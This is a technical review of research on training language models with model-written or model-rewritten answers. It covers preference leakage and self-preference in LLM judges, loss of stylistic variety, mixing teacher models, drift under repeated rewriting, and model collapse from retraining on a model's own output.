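GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each answered the same 30,000 requests. The researchers trained two pretrained models, Mistral 7B and Qwen 2.5 14B, on each set of answers, producing three versions of each model. GPT-4o, Gemini and Llama then compared the versions in pairs on two benchmarks, the 500 difficult questions of Arena-Hard and the 805 easier ones of AlpacaEval 2.0.

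Let $W_{ij}$ be the share of comparisons that model $i$'s student wins when model $j$ is the judge. The preference leakage score is

$$\mathrm{PLS}(i,j)=\frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{W_{ii}-A_{ij}}{A_{ij}}+\frac{W_{jj}-A_{ji}}{A_{ji}}\right),\qquad A_{ij}=\frac{W_{ii}+W_{ij}}{2}$$

The preference leakage score measures the percentage by which each student's win rate under its own teacher exceeds its average win rate under the two judges. On AlpacaEval 2.0, GPT-4o's Mistral student beat Gemini's in 55.1% of comparisons when GPT-4o judged, but in only 36.8% when Gemini judged. Its average is 45.95%, and 55.1% is 19.9% higher than that. Gemini's student won 63.2% under Gemini and 44.9% under GPT-4o. Its average is 54.05%, and 63.2% is 16.9% higher. The score is the mean of 19.9% and 16.9%, which is 18.4%.

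If there are no ties, the formula reduces to $d/\big(4a(1-a)\big)$, where $d=W_{ii}-W_{ij}$ is the gap between the two judges and $a$ is $A_{ij}$. For evenly matched students, $4a(1-a)$ is close to 1, so the score is roughly $d$, here 18.3 points. The score therefore depends on how much the two judges disagree and uses no human judgments.

The table gives the average over both benchmarks, including pairs with Claude 3.5 Sonnet that the researchers added later.

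| Teachers, who are also the judges | Mistral 7B students | Qwen 2.5 14B students |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 | 23.6% | 27.9% |
| Llama 3.3 and Gemini 1.5 | 16.4% | 21.9% |
| Gemini 1.5 and Claude 3.5 | 11.8% | 14.8% |
| GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 | 10.4% | 11.7% |
| GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 | −0.1% | 1.7% |
| Llama 3.3 and Claude 3.5 | −3.5% | 0.9% |

The large scores are unlikely to be due to chance, but their size depends on how the judging prompt is worded. When Li and colleagues reworded it, the score for GPT-4o and Gemini on Arena-Hard rose from 28.7% to 38.7%.

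Both pairs without leakage include Llama. Li and colleagues had three people judge 100 of the comparisons. Relative to those human judgments, Gemini favoured its own students most and Llama favoured its own least. Li and colleagues suggest that Llama's answers have a less distinctive style, which leaves its students less to copy.

That can't be the whole explanation for GPT-4o and Llama. GPT-4o also favoured its students in the human comparison, so if Llama were neutral, the two should have disagreed about which student was better. Perhaps Llama has a similar bias, and both overrate GPT-4o's student by about the same amount, which would put the score near zero. A score near zero shows that two judges agree on average, but it doesn't show that either is fair.

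### What makes it larger or smaller

Leakage grew with the share of training answers that came from the judge. The researchers tested shares of 10%, 30%, 50% and 70%, with the rest written by people or by other models, and found no level below which the bias vanished. This fits the earlier finding that a student can pick up a format from 5% of its data.

Smaller students generally had higher scores, though not in strict order. With GPT-4o and Gemini as teachers, the average score was 35.4% for the 3-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 model and 27.9% for the 14-billion-parameter one. For Llama 3, it was 26.8% at 1 billion parameters and 23.4% at 8 billion. Li and colleagues think small models may learn little from the data beyond features that recur all the time, such as format.

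The training method mattered far more. Supervised fine-tuning of the Mistral students on answers from GPT-4o or Gemini gave a score of 23.6%. The score fell to 5.2% when the students first learned from human answers and then went through direct preference optimisation, with GPT-4o or Gemini only picking the better of two responses. Showing a student four of the teacher's answers in its prompt, without training, gave −2.7%. So most of the leakage came from training on the teacher's own words.

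The bias can also appear when the judge is a different model related to the teacher. The score was 8.9% when GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini 1.5 Pro judged students of GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Flash, and 2.8% when the judges were the older GPT-3.5 Turbo and Gemini 1.0 Pro. When a Mistral model trained on the judge's answers wrote the data for a new student, the score was still about 20%, so putting another model between the judge and the student offered little protection.

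Leakage was lowest for maths questions, which have definite answers, and higher for writing and programming. Similarly, bias was greater where the judges' stated reasons concerned fairness than where they concerned completeness.

When asked to identify their own students, the judges did about as well as guessing. A small classifier trained to identify the teacher was right 82.4% of the time, so the answers did contain clues to it. The judges' near-chance results are evidence against recognition as the cause of leakage, at least if a judge can report what it recognises.

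To find out what the judges were responding to, the researchers had Qwen3-8B rewrite the students' answers before the judges saw them. For GPT-4o and Gemini, the score fell from 17.5% to 9.0% when Qwen neutralised the style, to 9.8% when it neutralised the format and to 11.2% when it changed the wording. For Llama and Gemini the drop was smaller, from 18.8% to about 14.5% at the lowest.

They also tested corrections against human judgements, using GPT-4 to judge Alpaca and other students of GPT models. They measured how much more often GPT-4 wrongly chose a related student's answer than wrongly rejected it.

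| Correction | Excess errors in the related model's favour, in points |
|---|---|
| None | 17.8 |
| Warning the judge to be impartial | 18.3 |
| Asking it to reason step by step | 15.6 |
| Paraphrasing | 18.7 |
| Subtracting one overall estimate of the bias | 20.7 |
| Subtracting an estimate from similar comparisons | 7.3 |

Only the last made a large difference, and it needs a separate set of comparisons to estimate the bias. Paraphrasing nearly halved the disagreement between GPT-4o and Gemini in the previous experiment but did nothing here. The different models and data may explain the different results, but paraphrasing may also make two judges agree more with each other without making either agree more with people.

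The effect on public rankings is uncertain. Three Vicuna models, which were trained on ChatGPT's answers, ranked on average 1.33 places higher on AlpacaEval 2.0, where GPT-4 is the judge, than on a leaderboard based on human votes. This difference could easily be noise, since it is only about one place and comes from three models.

### One taste applied three times

In a rewriting pipeline, one model can write the new answers, filter out the bad ones and grade the trained student. Return to the rewriter that adds a closing summary to 40% of answers when nobody asked for one. Suppose that, as a filter, it keeps answers with a summary twice as often as answers without. The share with a summary in the training set is then

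$$\frac{2\times 0.4}{2\times 0.4+0.6}\approx 57\%$$

Suppose the same model then compares the student with one trained on the human originals, which never have a summary. If the two students are equally good, a fair judge would pick each one half the time. A judge that picks the answer with a summary 60% of the time, and otherwise picks each student equally often, gives the new student $0.57\times0.6+0.43\times0.5$, or about 56% of the wins. The developer sees a modest improvement and keeps the rewriter. Nobody can tell from the results that the summaries are responsible, because every stage that could have caught them used a model that favors them.

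Real pipelines may show less of this bias, since some models penalize their own text. Where models favor their own text, Pombal and colleagues warn of a feedback loop in which models learn to satisfy their own preferences instead of getting better at the task.

Several results already described relied on a judge related to the model that wrote the answers. In *SCAR*, GPT-4 judged GPT-3.5 Turbo's rewrites to be as correct as the human originals, and that rating may be generous. The students' coding scores don't have this weakness because they came from running the code.

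### What an independent check would need

Running code or checking a final number against the correct answer removes the need for a judge, but neither method works for essays or advice. For those, a developer can use human judges or unrelated models, or control for length and style.

Human judges don't share a model's training, but they cost much more. Yang and colleagues paid $77.81 to have two models score 2,000 answers and estimated that human scores would have cost $5,000 to $7,500. Human judges also disagree with each other. In *Who Judges Matters* (2026), Awuni, Achenie and colleagues had three language researchers compare 400 pairs of answers. They excluded one researcher for not meeting their quality criteria, and the other two agreed on 266 pairs. Style can sway people too. Crowdworkers rated early imitators of ChatGPT highly because the answers sounded right. A developer who uses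 people to detect drift therefore needs raters with the time and knowledge to check what an answer says.

Using judges from other companies is a cheap way to remove one source of bias. Awuni and colleagues compared four families of open models and found that answers received 3.4 to 8.4 points more support from a judge of the same family than from the other judges. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), a study of medical answers, judges favoured answers from models in their own family about as much as their own answers. Telling the judges who wrote each answer changed the bias by only about 8%, so hiding the author's name is no substitute for using a judge from another family.

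Judges don't always favour answers from their own model family. *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026) found no such bias in its data. *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), which tests models for undesirable behaviour, had judges from three families score the same answers. Pairs of judges gave the same verdict 74% to 86% of the time, the ranking of models held across judges, and same-family bias was a few points at most.

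But judges from different companies can agree because they share a taste. Żatuchin (2026), in *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text*, reanalysed an experiment in which five models from 2024 or earlier chose between human and model-written descriptions. Each of the five chose GPT-4's product descriptions over the human ones in 77% to 95% of cases, while people did so in 36%. Any extra preference for a model's own text averaged 1.9 points and could have been zero. (Żatuchin sells measurements of how AI systems describe brands, but the underlying data are public.)

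An unrelated judge can reveal only so much about rewriting, because current rewriters from competing companies change human text in much the same direction. A judge from another company may well approve of the changes they share. A larger panel doesn't solve this problem, since a vote can't cancel a preference that all the members have. Pombal and colleagues found that a majority vote of judges from five model families reduced self-preference but didn't eliminate it.

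It can also be hard to tell which judges are unrelated to the writer. Companies seldom disclose whose answers they trained on, and a model trained on another model's answers tends to pick up some of its judgements. Checking a judge's overall agreement with people isn't enough either, because a single accuracy figure can hide a bias toward long answers. *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (2026) found this bias in three of the four judges it tested.

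Controls for length and style address the visible part of the bias. AlpacaEval 2.0 corrects for length but still showed leakage of 18% to 20% when Gemini was paired with GPT-4o or Llama. When Awuni and colleagues controlled for length and for a general measure of similarity in style, the family effect hardly changed, though their style measure didn't count specific features such as lists and headings. The effect shrank by 61% when they controlled for how predictable each answer was to the judge, which supports the familiarity explanation without proving it.

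A stronger control rewrites both answers into one style before the judge sees them. According to Żatuchin, *Beyond the Surface* (2025) found that this cut self-preference by a third to a half. However, the model that does the rewriting can change the content as well as the style. A common style also hides any improvement in layout that the developer wanted, because the judge compares the rewritten versions instead of the answers users would see.

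## Human, single-model and mixed-model training data compared

If developers can't rely on a judge to notice drift, they can try to prevent it by choosing who writes the training answers. Schaffelder and Gatt (2025), in *Synthetic Eggs in Many Baskets*, compared answers written by people, by one model, and by a mixture of four models. All three sets answered the same requests from Dolly-15K, a public dataset that pairs about 15,000 requests, from factual questions to creative writing, with human-written answers.

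Schaffelder and Gatt used Llama 3.1 to write the single-model answers, and Llama plus three models of similar size from other companies to write the mixture. They did this with small, medium and large models. The large models were Llama 3.1 405B, GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and DeepSeek-V3. They then used LoRA to train the instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.1 with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters.

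### How the answers differed

Human answers averaged 78.5 tokens and model answers averaged 243.2. People also repeated themselves less. On a scale where 100 means no word or short phrase recurs within an answer, people scored 89.2 and the twelve models scored between 75.8 and 86.5. Length could explain part of that gap, since a longer answer has more room for repetition.

The growth of vocabulary is a fairer comparison, because it allows for the amount of text. Heaps' law describes it as

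$$V(n)=K\,n^{\beta}$$

where $V(n)$ is the number of different words in a text of length $n$, and $K$ and $\beta$ are fitted to the data. The exponent $\beta$ was 0.62 for people and 0.53 to 0.58 for the models. Doubling the amount of text therefore adds 53% to the human vocabulary but only 44% to 49% to a model's. At a million tokens, the fitted curves give a vocabulary of about 64,000 for people and 43,000 for Llama 3.1 8B. Many people wrote the human answers, each with their own vocabulary, so this compares a crowd with a single writer. A developer choosing between human answers and one rewriter faces the same comparison.

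The datasets looked almost equally varied in meaning (0.97 for people and 0.95 for models, where 1 is the most varied). But this score compares answers to different questions, so it mostly reflects the variety of the questions. It can't show whether four models gave the same answer to the same question.

### What the students learned

The table gives results for students whose training answers came from models of their own size, so the single model is the student itself.

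| Student and training answers | Perplexity of its answers, under the original model | Its perplexity on human answers | Self-preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B, no further training | 1.30 | 8.33 | 0.258 |
| One model | 1.26 | 11.04 | 0.193 |
| Four models | 1.38 | 6.88 | 0.159 |
| People | 2.68 | 4.34 | −0.013 |
| Llama 70B, no further training | 1.20 | 5.94 | 0.238 |
| One model | 1.15 | 5.86 | 0.179 |
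| Four models | 1.26 | 4.42 | 0.126 |
| People | 2.41 | 3.68 | 0.060 |

For the first measure, each student answered about 1,500 new questions, and the original Llama model scored how surprising the answers were. If a student scores lower than the original model does on its own answers, the student is keeping closer to what the original would most likely write. Training on one model's answers lowered the score slightly for both students, training on the mixture raised it slightly, and training on human answers roughly doubled it. A high score isn't good in itself, since random letters would score very high.

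The second measure guards against that by testing how well the student predicts what people wrote. Training on the mixture gave the 8B student 36% of the improvement that training on human answers did, and gave the 70B student 67%. The human-trained students had an advantage on this measure because the test answers came from the same dataset as their training answers.

Training the 8B model on its own answers made it worse at predicting human text. In theory, a model that trains on its own samples should stay the same on average. However, Schaffelder and Gatt generated the answers at a temperature of 0.7, which makes likely words even more likely. If a model would normally choose one of two words 80% of the time, it chooses that word 88% of the time at this setting, and the student learns the higher rate. This may partly explain the result, although the 70B model hardly changed when it trained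 on its own answers.

Self-preference is harder to interpret. The students compared pairs of news summaries, and the score is their average preference for Llama's summaries minus that for the others. All training reduced the score, and training on human answers reduced it most. But the original Llama had written the Llama summaries, so a student that had moved away from Llama's style was no longer judging its own text. The 8B student trained on human answers chose each source's summaries almost exactly half the time, including those written by people. That could mean it had become unbiased, or that it could no longer distinguish good summaries from bad ones.

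The 70B model also trained on answers from the small and large groups, where the single teacher was a different Llama model. In both cases, it again predicted human text better after training on the mixture than on the single teacher's answers (5.11 against 6.88, and 4.86 against 5.71). Students trained on the mixture also used more varied wording within their own answers in all four comparisons, but only two of the differences were statistically significant.

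Schaffelder and Gatt conclude that mixing sources can limit the narrowing, but they acknowledge that their design doesn't isolate diversity as the cause. The single-model data always came from Llama, whose answers had the least varied wording in every size group, so replacing it with Qwen or GPT-4o alone might also have limited the narrowing.

### The price of variety

*SCAR* gives a reason to prefer one consistent writer. Besides the coding experiment, Li and colleagues trained Llama 3 8B on general questions paired with human answers, a chat model's rewrites of those answers, or the chat model's own answers. They measured how often a judge model preferred the trained model's answers to GPT-4's, correcting for length. The rate was 1.9% with human answers, 3.6% with GPT-3.5 Turbo's rewrites and 5.7% with GPT-3.5 Turbo's own answers. Training on Llama 2 13B's answers gave 6.2%, although GPT-4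 had rated those answers less helpful than the human ones. The judge was another Llama model, and a bias toward chatbot style could have produced the same pattern.

The researchers then trained a program to rank examples by how closely they matched a single model's style, provided their quality was high enough. After discarding all but the top examples, between 75% and 99.3% of a dataset, they could still train models that matched or beat those trained on all of it. Consistency thus makes each example more useful. This is compatible with Schaffelder and Gatt's findings, which concern how varied a student's writing is rather than how well it does a task, because a student trained on one style can answer better and still sound more like one writer.

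Newer work on reasoning also suggests that careless mixing can do harm. *Which Reasoning Trajectories Teach Students to Reason Better?* (2026) found that teachers from unfamiliar model families often gave worse results, and that a stronger teacher didn't reliably produce a better student. In the alternating method of Huang and colleagues, the student supplies its own style words. This beat plain training on the teacher's answers by 1.07% when the teacher came from the student's family, 3.45% when it was DeepSeek's R1 and 16.79% when it was GPT-OSS. *The Whole Is Greater Than the Sum of Its Parts* (2026) describes combining several teachers as difficult because each reasons in a recognisable way. Its method accounts for how compatible each teacher is with the student as training proceeds.

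Variety can also improve performance. In *BARE* (2025), a small Llama model scored 22.5% on school maths after training on more varied problems from a pretrained-only Llama model, and 17.8% after training on problems from the instruction-tuned version. The variety was in the problems, which came from one model, so a developer may be able to vary what a dataset covers while keeping its style consistent.

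### When the teachers agree

If each of $m$ teachers answers an equal share of the requests, the student's target is the average of their distributions:

$$q_{\text{mix}}(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{m}\sum_{k=1}^{m}q_k(y\mid x)$$

Suppose four teachers contribute equally to a mixture, and one adds a closing summary to 40% of its answers while the others never do. Summaries then appear in 10% of the mixture. If all four add them at that rate, the share is 40%. Even 10% may be enough to affect the student's style, since a student can learn much of a format that appears in 5% of its training data.

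Mixing teacher models helps only to the extent that their answers differ. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) asked 25 models 100 open-ended questions, 50 times each. For each pair of models, the average similarity between embeddings of their answers was between 0.71 and 0.82. DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o, from rival companies, scored 0.81 and used some of the same phrases in an advertisement for phone cases. When asked for a metaphor about time, most models compared it to a river. Jiang and colleagues warn that combining models may not produce real diversity. They suggest shared data or training on other models' output as possible causes, but didn't test either.

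Jiang and colleagues compared these similarity scores with those for answers to different questions, which are only 0.1 to 0.2. That baseline is too low, because any two sensible answers to the same question will be more similar than that. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) reanalysed the original answers in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* and found that even answers expressing different ideas typically scored 0.70 to 0.72 if they addressed the same question. Some excess similarity remained, since pairs in the original study scored above 0.8 two to three times as often as pairs with different ideas.

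Schaeffer and colleagues also point out that the original study had no human answers for comparison. People asked about time might well compare it to a river too. *The Multilingual Artificial Hivemind* (Davey, Adelöw and colleagues, 2026) added a human baseline, with about three human answers to each of 390 questions in 13 languages. Two people's answers to the same question had an average similarity of 0.657, two models' answers 0.750, and two answers from the same model 0.857. For 245 of the 253 pairs of models, the models' answers were more alike than people's. The eight exceptions all involved very small models that often wrote nonsense outside English. Wenger and Kenett (2025), in *We're Different, We're the Same*, had reached a similar conclusion using standard creativity tests.

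Switching models recovers about half of the variety lost by replacing several people with one model, since 0.750 is roughly midway between 0.857 and 0.657. This estimate is rough because Davey and colleagues checked the comparison between models with only one encoder and did not train a student model on the answers.

The half that mixing recovers seems to be mostly form. Qiu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens*, compared 18 models on 25 measures. For each measure, they calculated

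$$N=\frac{D_{\text{random}}-D_{\text{inter}}}{D_{\text{random}}-D_{\text{intra}}}$$

where $D_{\text{intra}}$ is the average difference between two answers by one model to the same question, $D_{\text{inter}}$ is the same for two different models, and $D_{\text{random}}$ is the difference between randomly paired answers. A score of 1 means that different models are as alike as one model is to itself, and 0 means that they are no more alike than random pairs. Overall content scored 0.91, emotional vocabulary 0.80 and the use of function words 0.70. The use of headers scored 0.24, the way answers open 0.12 and the way they close 0.10.

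The content score probably overstates how similar the models' ideas are, because random pairs mostly answer different questions. Still, the pattern fits the earlier studies of rewriting, in which competing models shifted pronouns, function words and emotional language in the same direction. Using several teachers should dilute one model's habitual opening or closing line, but not those shared shifts. Qiu and colleagues also compared models released from 2024 to 2026. On most measures that changed, each model's answers had become more alike while different models had moved further apart, so mixing teachers may now dilute each model's habits more than it used to.

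A developer can also vary the instructions. Schaeffer and colleagues asked 15 models for metaphors using several prompts, including one that told the model it was a poet known for startling images. The answers' embeddings became much more varied, and the share of classifiable answers that used the most common idea fell from 48% to about 34%. But the number of distinct ideas didn't rise significantly.

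### Keeping some human answers

Ashok and May (2024), in *A Little Human Data Goes A Long Way*, replaced increasing shares of the human training examples with GPT-3.5 Turbo's in eight datasets for checking facts and answering questions about a text. Replacing up to 90% usually lowered accuracy only a little, but replacing the last 10% lowered it a lot. Including 125 human examples in a set of 5,000 reliably helped. They estimated how many additional model-written examples would match the benefit of 200 human ones, and the median estimate ranged from 237 to 36,901 across datasets.

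*What Matters in LLM-generated Data* (2025) seems to contradict this finding, reporting that even 10% model-written text raised a student's loss on test data. The two results may measure different things, since loss responds to small changes in wording, even when a student's answer would still be correct.

For drift, a small human share does much less than Ashok and May's results might suggest. If 40% of a rewriter's answers end with a needless summary and 10% of the dataset is untouched human text with none, 36% of the training answers still have one. Human examples may teach a student things that the rewriter's answers lack, but they dilute a habit only in proportion to their number. (Keeping the original human data through later rounds of training is a separate safeguard.)

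### Smaller edits and fewer stock phrases

The easiest way to limit a rewriter's influence on style is to ask it for smaller changes. Models changed student essays far less when researchers asked them only to correct the grammar than when researchers asked for a rewrite. A developer can measure the remaining changes by giving the rewriter answers that people have already checked and found correct. These answers need no edits, so any edit is unwanted, and the developer can count which kinds recur.

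Whether model-written answers look as varied as human ones depends on the measure. After Li and colleagues filtered GPT-3.5 Turbo's coding rewrites by how surprising they were, the rewrites varied in perplexity as much as the human answers (both had a standard deviation of 0.33), but their vocabulary was still much more uniform.

Stock phrases are easier to find. Paech, Roush and colleagues (2025), in *Antislop*, had each model write 2,000 stories, then divided the frequency of every word and short phrase by its frequency in human writing. The name Elara was 85,513 times as frequent in the stories by Google's Gemma 3 12B as in the human writing. Different model families overuse different phrases, so a developer needs a separate list for each rewriter.

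Paech and colleagues tested several ways of suppressing such phrases in Gemma. When the model writes a listed phrase, one program returns to the start of the phrase, makes its first token less likely and has the model choose again. This removed every listed phrase without lowering writing quality, but slowed generation by 69% to 96%. Banning the first token of each phrase outright reduced writing quality to 28 out of 100 with a list of 8,000 phrases, because it also banned harmless words that began the same way.

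They also trained the model to prefer other tokens at those points, while penalising changes to the rest of its predictions. This removed 83% to 92% of the listed phrases and kept quality within 1% of the original. Direct preference optimisation on the same examples removed 80% to 82% and lowered quality by 6 to 15 points. A developer could presumably apply these methods to a rewriter before it produces training data. The methods would remove listed wording, but not a needless summary phrased differently each time.

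### Comparing with human text

A broader check compares many features of style with human text. *How Human-Like Are Large Language Models?* (2026) used 67 linguistic features and found that models varied less than people in four of five kinds of text, but more in the fifth, everyday British conversation. The human reference therefore has to be the same kind of text as the training answers. Rewriting makes this easier because the original answers are a perfectly matched reference.

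The features also have to suit the kind of drift being measured. In a test by Qiu and colleagues, people judged how similar pairs of answers were in form. Their ratings correlated at 0.59 with whether both answers used lists, but at only 0.14 with embedding similarity, which was not statistically significant. For changes of layout, the number of lists and headers and the length of the answer are more informative than an embedding.

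Myakala, Namburi and colleagues (2026), in *SynthSentry*, combine several features into one warning score:

$$s=\sqrt{(f-\mu)^\top\Sigma^{-1}(f-\mu)}$$

Here $f$ lists the features of a dataset, and $\mu$ and $\Sigma$ are the mean and covariance of those features in human text. The score is large when a dataset differs from human text by more than human texts usually differ from one another. In a very small test with artificially repetitive text, the score tracked the share of contamination well (rank correlation 0.93), but vocabulary variety alone did slightly better (0.97).

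When they set the alarm threshold on the same few texts that defined normal writing, it wrongly flagged 21% of clean legal documents instead of the intended 5%. Setting it on separate texts fixed this. Discarding the most suspicious three quarters of a dataset also removed some of the facts they wanted the model to learn.

### Matching the whole distribution

All these controls change the data or check it. In May 2026, a developer who writes as Rosmine proposed changing the training method. The post, *Fixing LLM writing with Distribution Fine Tuning*, starts from the observation that supervised fine-tuning on human text doesn't produce a model that writes like the text. Rosmine trained Alibaba's Qwen3 models on 185,000 web articles and compared their output with 2,000 others. The main measure was the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD):

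$$\mathrm{MMD}^2(P,Q)=\mathbb{E}[k(x,x')]+\mathbb{E}[k(y,y')]-2\,\mathbb{E}[k(x,y)]$$

Here $x$ and $x'$ are human texts, $y$ and $y'$ are model texts, and $k$ is high when two texts have similar embeddings. The result is positive if texts resemble others from their own group more than texts from the other group, and zero only if the two distributions match. For a second measure, GPT-5.4 mini chose between human and model texts, and a score of 1.0 means it chose both equally often. A third measure compared token frequencies.

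| 14-billion-parameter model | MMD (lower is better) | Judge's score (1.0 is a tie with people) | Difference in token frequencies (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning, best result on each measure | 0.037 | 0.49 | 0.0039 |
| Distribution Fine Tuning | 0.018 | 0.80 | 0.0036 |

Changing the temperature didn't fix the problems with ordinary fine-tuning. At 0.7, 53% of the model's texts had three sentences in a row that began with the same word, compared with 17% of human texts. At 1.0, this fell to 16%, but 36% of the texts contained stray non-English characters. With the new method, 19% of texts had the repeated openings and 8% had stray characters, still far more than the 0.1% of human texts that had them.

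Rosmine has not published how the method works and offers it as a service, so nobody else can repeat the result. A published method with a similar aim makes the result more plausible. In *Matching Features, Not Tokens*, Jelassi, Kwun and colleagues (2026) train a model by having it write continuations from several points in a text, then adjusting it to bring the features of those continuations closer to those of the reference text. On coding and translation, this gave higher accuracy than supervised fine-tuning, and the model also predicted the reference text better.

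Methods that match the distribution of the training answers could remove habits that ordinary fine-tuning leaves in place, if humans wrote those answers. If a rewriter model wrote them, a method that matched the distribution perfectly would reproduce the rewriter's habits.

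## Repeated rounds of rewriting and retraining

Developers have two ways to repeat the process that gives a student model its teacher's habits. In repeated rewriting, they pass the same text through a fixed model many times, which moves the text toward the model's preferences without changing the model. In repeated retraining, they train a model on its own output, have the new model write the next training set, and so on. The model changes each round and can lose variety even if it favors no particular style. A lab that has each new model rewrite the training answers for its successor may be doing both.

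### Where repeated rewriting ends

In the earlier example, closing summaries could only accumulate, because the rewriter never removed one. Real rewriters also take things out. Suppose that in each pass a rewriter adds a feature, say a bulleted list, to a share $a$ of the texts that lack it, and removes it from a share $b$ of the texts that have it. If $p_t$ is the share of texts with a list after $t$ passes, then

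$$p_{t+1} = p_t(1-b) + (1-p_t)\,a$$

The share stops changing when additions equal removals, which happens at $p^*=a/(a+b)$. Subtracting $p^*$ from both sides shows how the share gets there:

$$p_t - p^* = (1-a-b)^t\,(p_0-p^*)$$

Each pass multiplies the distance between the share and $p^*$ by $1-a-b$, so the share approaches $p^*$ from any starting point unless $a$ and $b$ are both 0 or both 1.

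Suppose a rewriter adds a list to $a=5\%$ of the texts without one and removes the list from $b=10\%$ of the texts with one. If 2% of the human texts have a list, the share rises to 6.7% after one pass and 27% after ten, and it approaches 33%. If 90% of the human texts had a list, the share would fall toward the same 33%.

The end point is hard to predict from a single pass. Where lists are rare, the rewriter has few to remove, so the result of the first pass depends mostly on $a$. With $b=0.5\%$ instead of 10%, the share after one pass would barely change, to 6.9%, but the end point would rise to 91%. To predict the end point, a developer also has to test the rewriter on texts that already have the feature and count how often it removes it.

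As with the summaries, a rewriter that receives fresh human text in every round stops at the first step, here 6.7%.

### Chains of real rewrites

Perez, Kovač and colleagues (2024), in *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game*, had each of six models process human-written texts in chains of 50 steps, using each output as the next input. They used three instructions, which were to rephrase the text without changing its meaning, to write a new text inspired by it, and to continue it. They ran five chains from each of 20 starting texts and tracked toxicity, positivity, reading difficulty and length.

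They then fitted a straight line, $x_{50}=I+s\,x_0$, to predict a property's final value from its initial value. Applying the line repeatedly converges to $I/(1-s)$. This matches the formula $a/(a+b)$, with $I$ in place of $a$ and $s$ in place of $1-a-b$, except that one step of the line covers 50 passes. They call the limit an attractor and $1-s$ its strength.

Every combination of model, instruction and property had such a limit, but any slope between −1 and 1 produces one, so the strength of the attraction is more informative. Attraction was strongest when models continued a text, weaker when they took inspiration from it and weakest when they rephrased it. Toxicity quickly fell to almost zero, whereas rephrased texts largely kept their original range of positivity. GPT-3.5 and Llama 3 8B tended to shorten texts, while Mixtral and GPT-4o mini lengthened them. A pull of only 1.4% per pass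 would produce a strength of 0.5 over 50 passes, so a rewriter that has to keep the meaning may move a text quite slowly.

The study also shows that a single pass can mislead someone choosing between rewriters. When models took inspiration from the text, Mistral 7B's output was less toxic than Llama 3 8B's after one pass, but after nine passes Llama's was much less toxic. The straight line also has limits, because with both Llama 3 models the positivity of the texts settled into two clusters, and a single average describes neither.

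Some chains never settle on one wording. In *Unveiling Attractor Cycles in Large Language Models*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) had models paraphrase sentences 15 times and found that each paraphrase tended to resemble the one from two steps before. In a sentence about the US Senate, GPT-4o mini called the filibuster a "safeguard", then a "protection", then a "safeguard" again. The formula can produce this alternation when a model swaps two synonyms almost every time, because $a$ and $b$ are then close to 1, so $1-a-b$ is negative and the share overshoots its end point at every pass.

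On a scale where 1 means a paraphrase is identical to the one two steps earlier, Llama 3 70B scored 0.60, GPT-4o 0.81 and Qwen2.5-7B 0.86. The cycle persisted when the researchers alternated between four models from three companies. The text also became steadily more predictable to Llama 3 8B even when other models had written it, which fits the earlier finding that competing rewriters change text in the same direction. But part of the repetition comes from the method, because the researchers generated ten paraphrases at each step and kept the most probable one.

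*Markovian Generation Chains in Large Language Models* (Geng, Mohamed and colleagues, 2026) found that when a model rewrites a text repeatedly, the way it picks its words makes a large difference. Models that always took the most likely token soon fell into short loops. Qwen2.5-7B, for example, alternated between "We begin with a prologue" and "We start with a prologue". Chains kept producing new versions for longer when the models sampled their tokens with some randomness. GPT-4o mini, asked to rephrase 450 sentences 500 times each, produced an average of 104 to 163 different versions per sentence, depending on where the sentences came from. In 66% to 76% of the chains, it was still writing new versions during the last 50 passes.

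These counts treat any difference in spelling or punctuation as a new version, so they are weak evidence about style. Geng and colleagues also used the first half of each chain to estimate how often one sentence leads to another, then calculated the long-run frequencies these estimates imply. These predicted the second half less well than the frequencies observed in the first half did. The chains had not reached their end point even after hundreds of passes, so $a/(a+b)$ is better as a guide to the direction of drift than as a forecast.

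Repeated rewriting can also increase variety, as Geng and colleagues point out. In the list example, when 2% of texts have a list, two texts picked at random differ in whether they have one about 4% of the time. When 33% have a list, they differ 44% of the time. If half the texts had originally had a list, the figure would have fallen from 50% to 44%. Whether a rewriter narrows a dataset therefore depends on how varied the dataset was at the start, and answers by many human writers are usually varied.

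### Retraining on a model's own output

Shumailov and colleagues brought wide attention to the fear that repeated retraining causes model collapse, with a paper in 2023 and another in *Nature* in 2024. *Position* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) goes through one of Shumailov and colleagues' examples, which replaces the language model with a normal distribution. The example starts with $n$ numbers drawn from a normal distribution. Each round estimates the mean and variance from the current numbers, then draws $n$ new numbers from the estimated distribution.

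If the estimate of the variance divides by $n$, it comes out slightly too small on average, because a sample lies closer to its own mean than to the true one:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sigma_{t+1}^2\mid\sigma_t^2\right]=\left(1-\tfrac1n\right)\sigma_t^2$$

With 100 numbers per round, the average variance falls to 37% of the original after 100 rounds and to less than 1% after 500. Each round loses a little of the variance on average, even though no one selects the numbers and the procedure isn't biased toward typical ones.

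Dividing by $n-1$ corrects the bias, so the average variance stays constant. The variance still shrinks toward zero in almost every run, and the average stays constant only because the variance becomes enormous in a few runs. *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025) argues that the single run matters more than the average, since a developer trains only one sequence of models. According to Suresh, Thangaraj and Khandavally (2024), in *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training*, the spread is roughly gone after $n$ rounds, which would be about 50,000 rounds for a training set of 50,000 answers.

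Rare words disappear much sooner. If a model learns only how often each word occurs and then writes a new corpus of the same length, a word that occurred $k$ times has a chance of about $e^{-k}$ of being left out. That is 37% for a word that occurred once and 5% for one that occurred three times. A model retrained on the new corpus gives a missing word zero probability, so the word cannot return. Suresh and colleagues show that the number of rounds before a word disappears is approximately proportional to how often it occurred at first. Real language models give some probability to words that are missing from the latest data, so they should lose words less abruptly.

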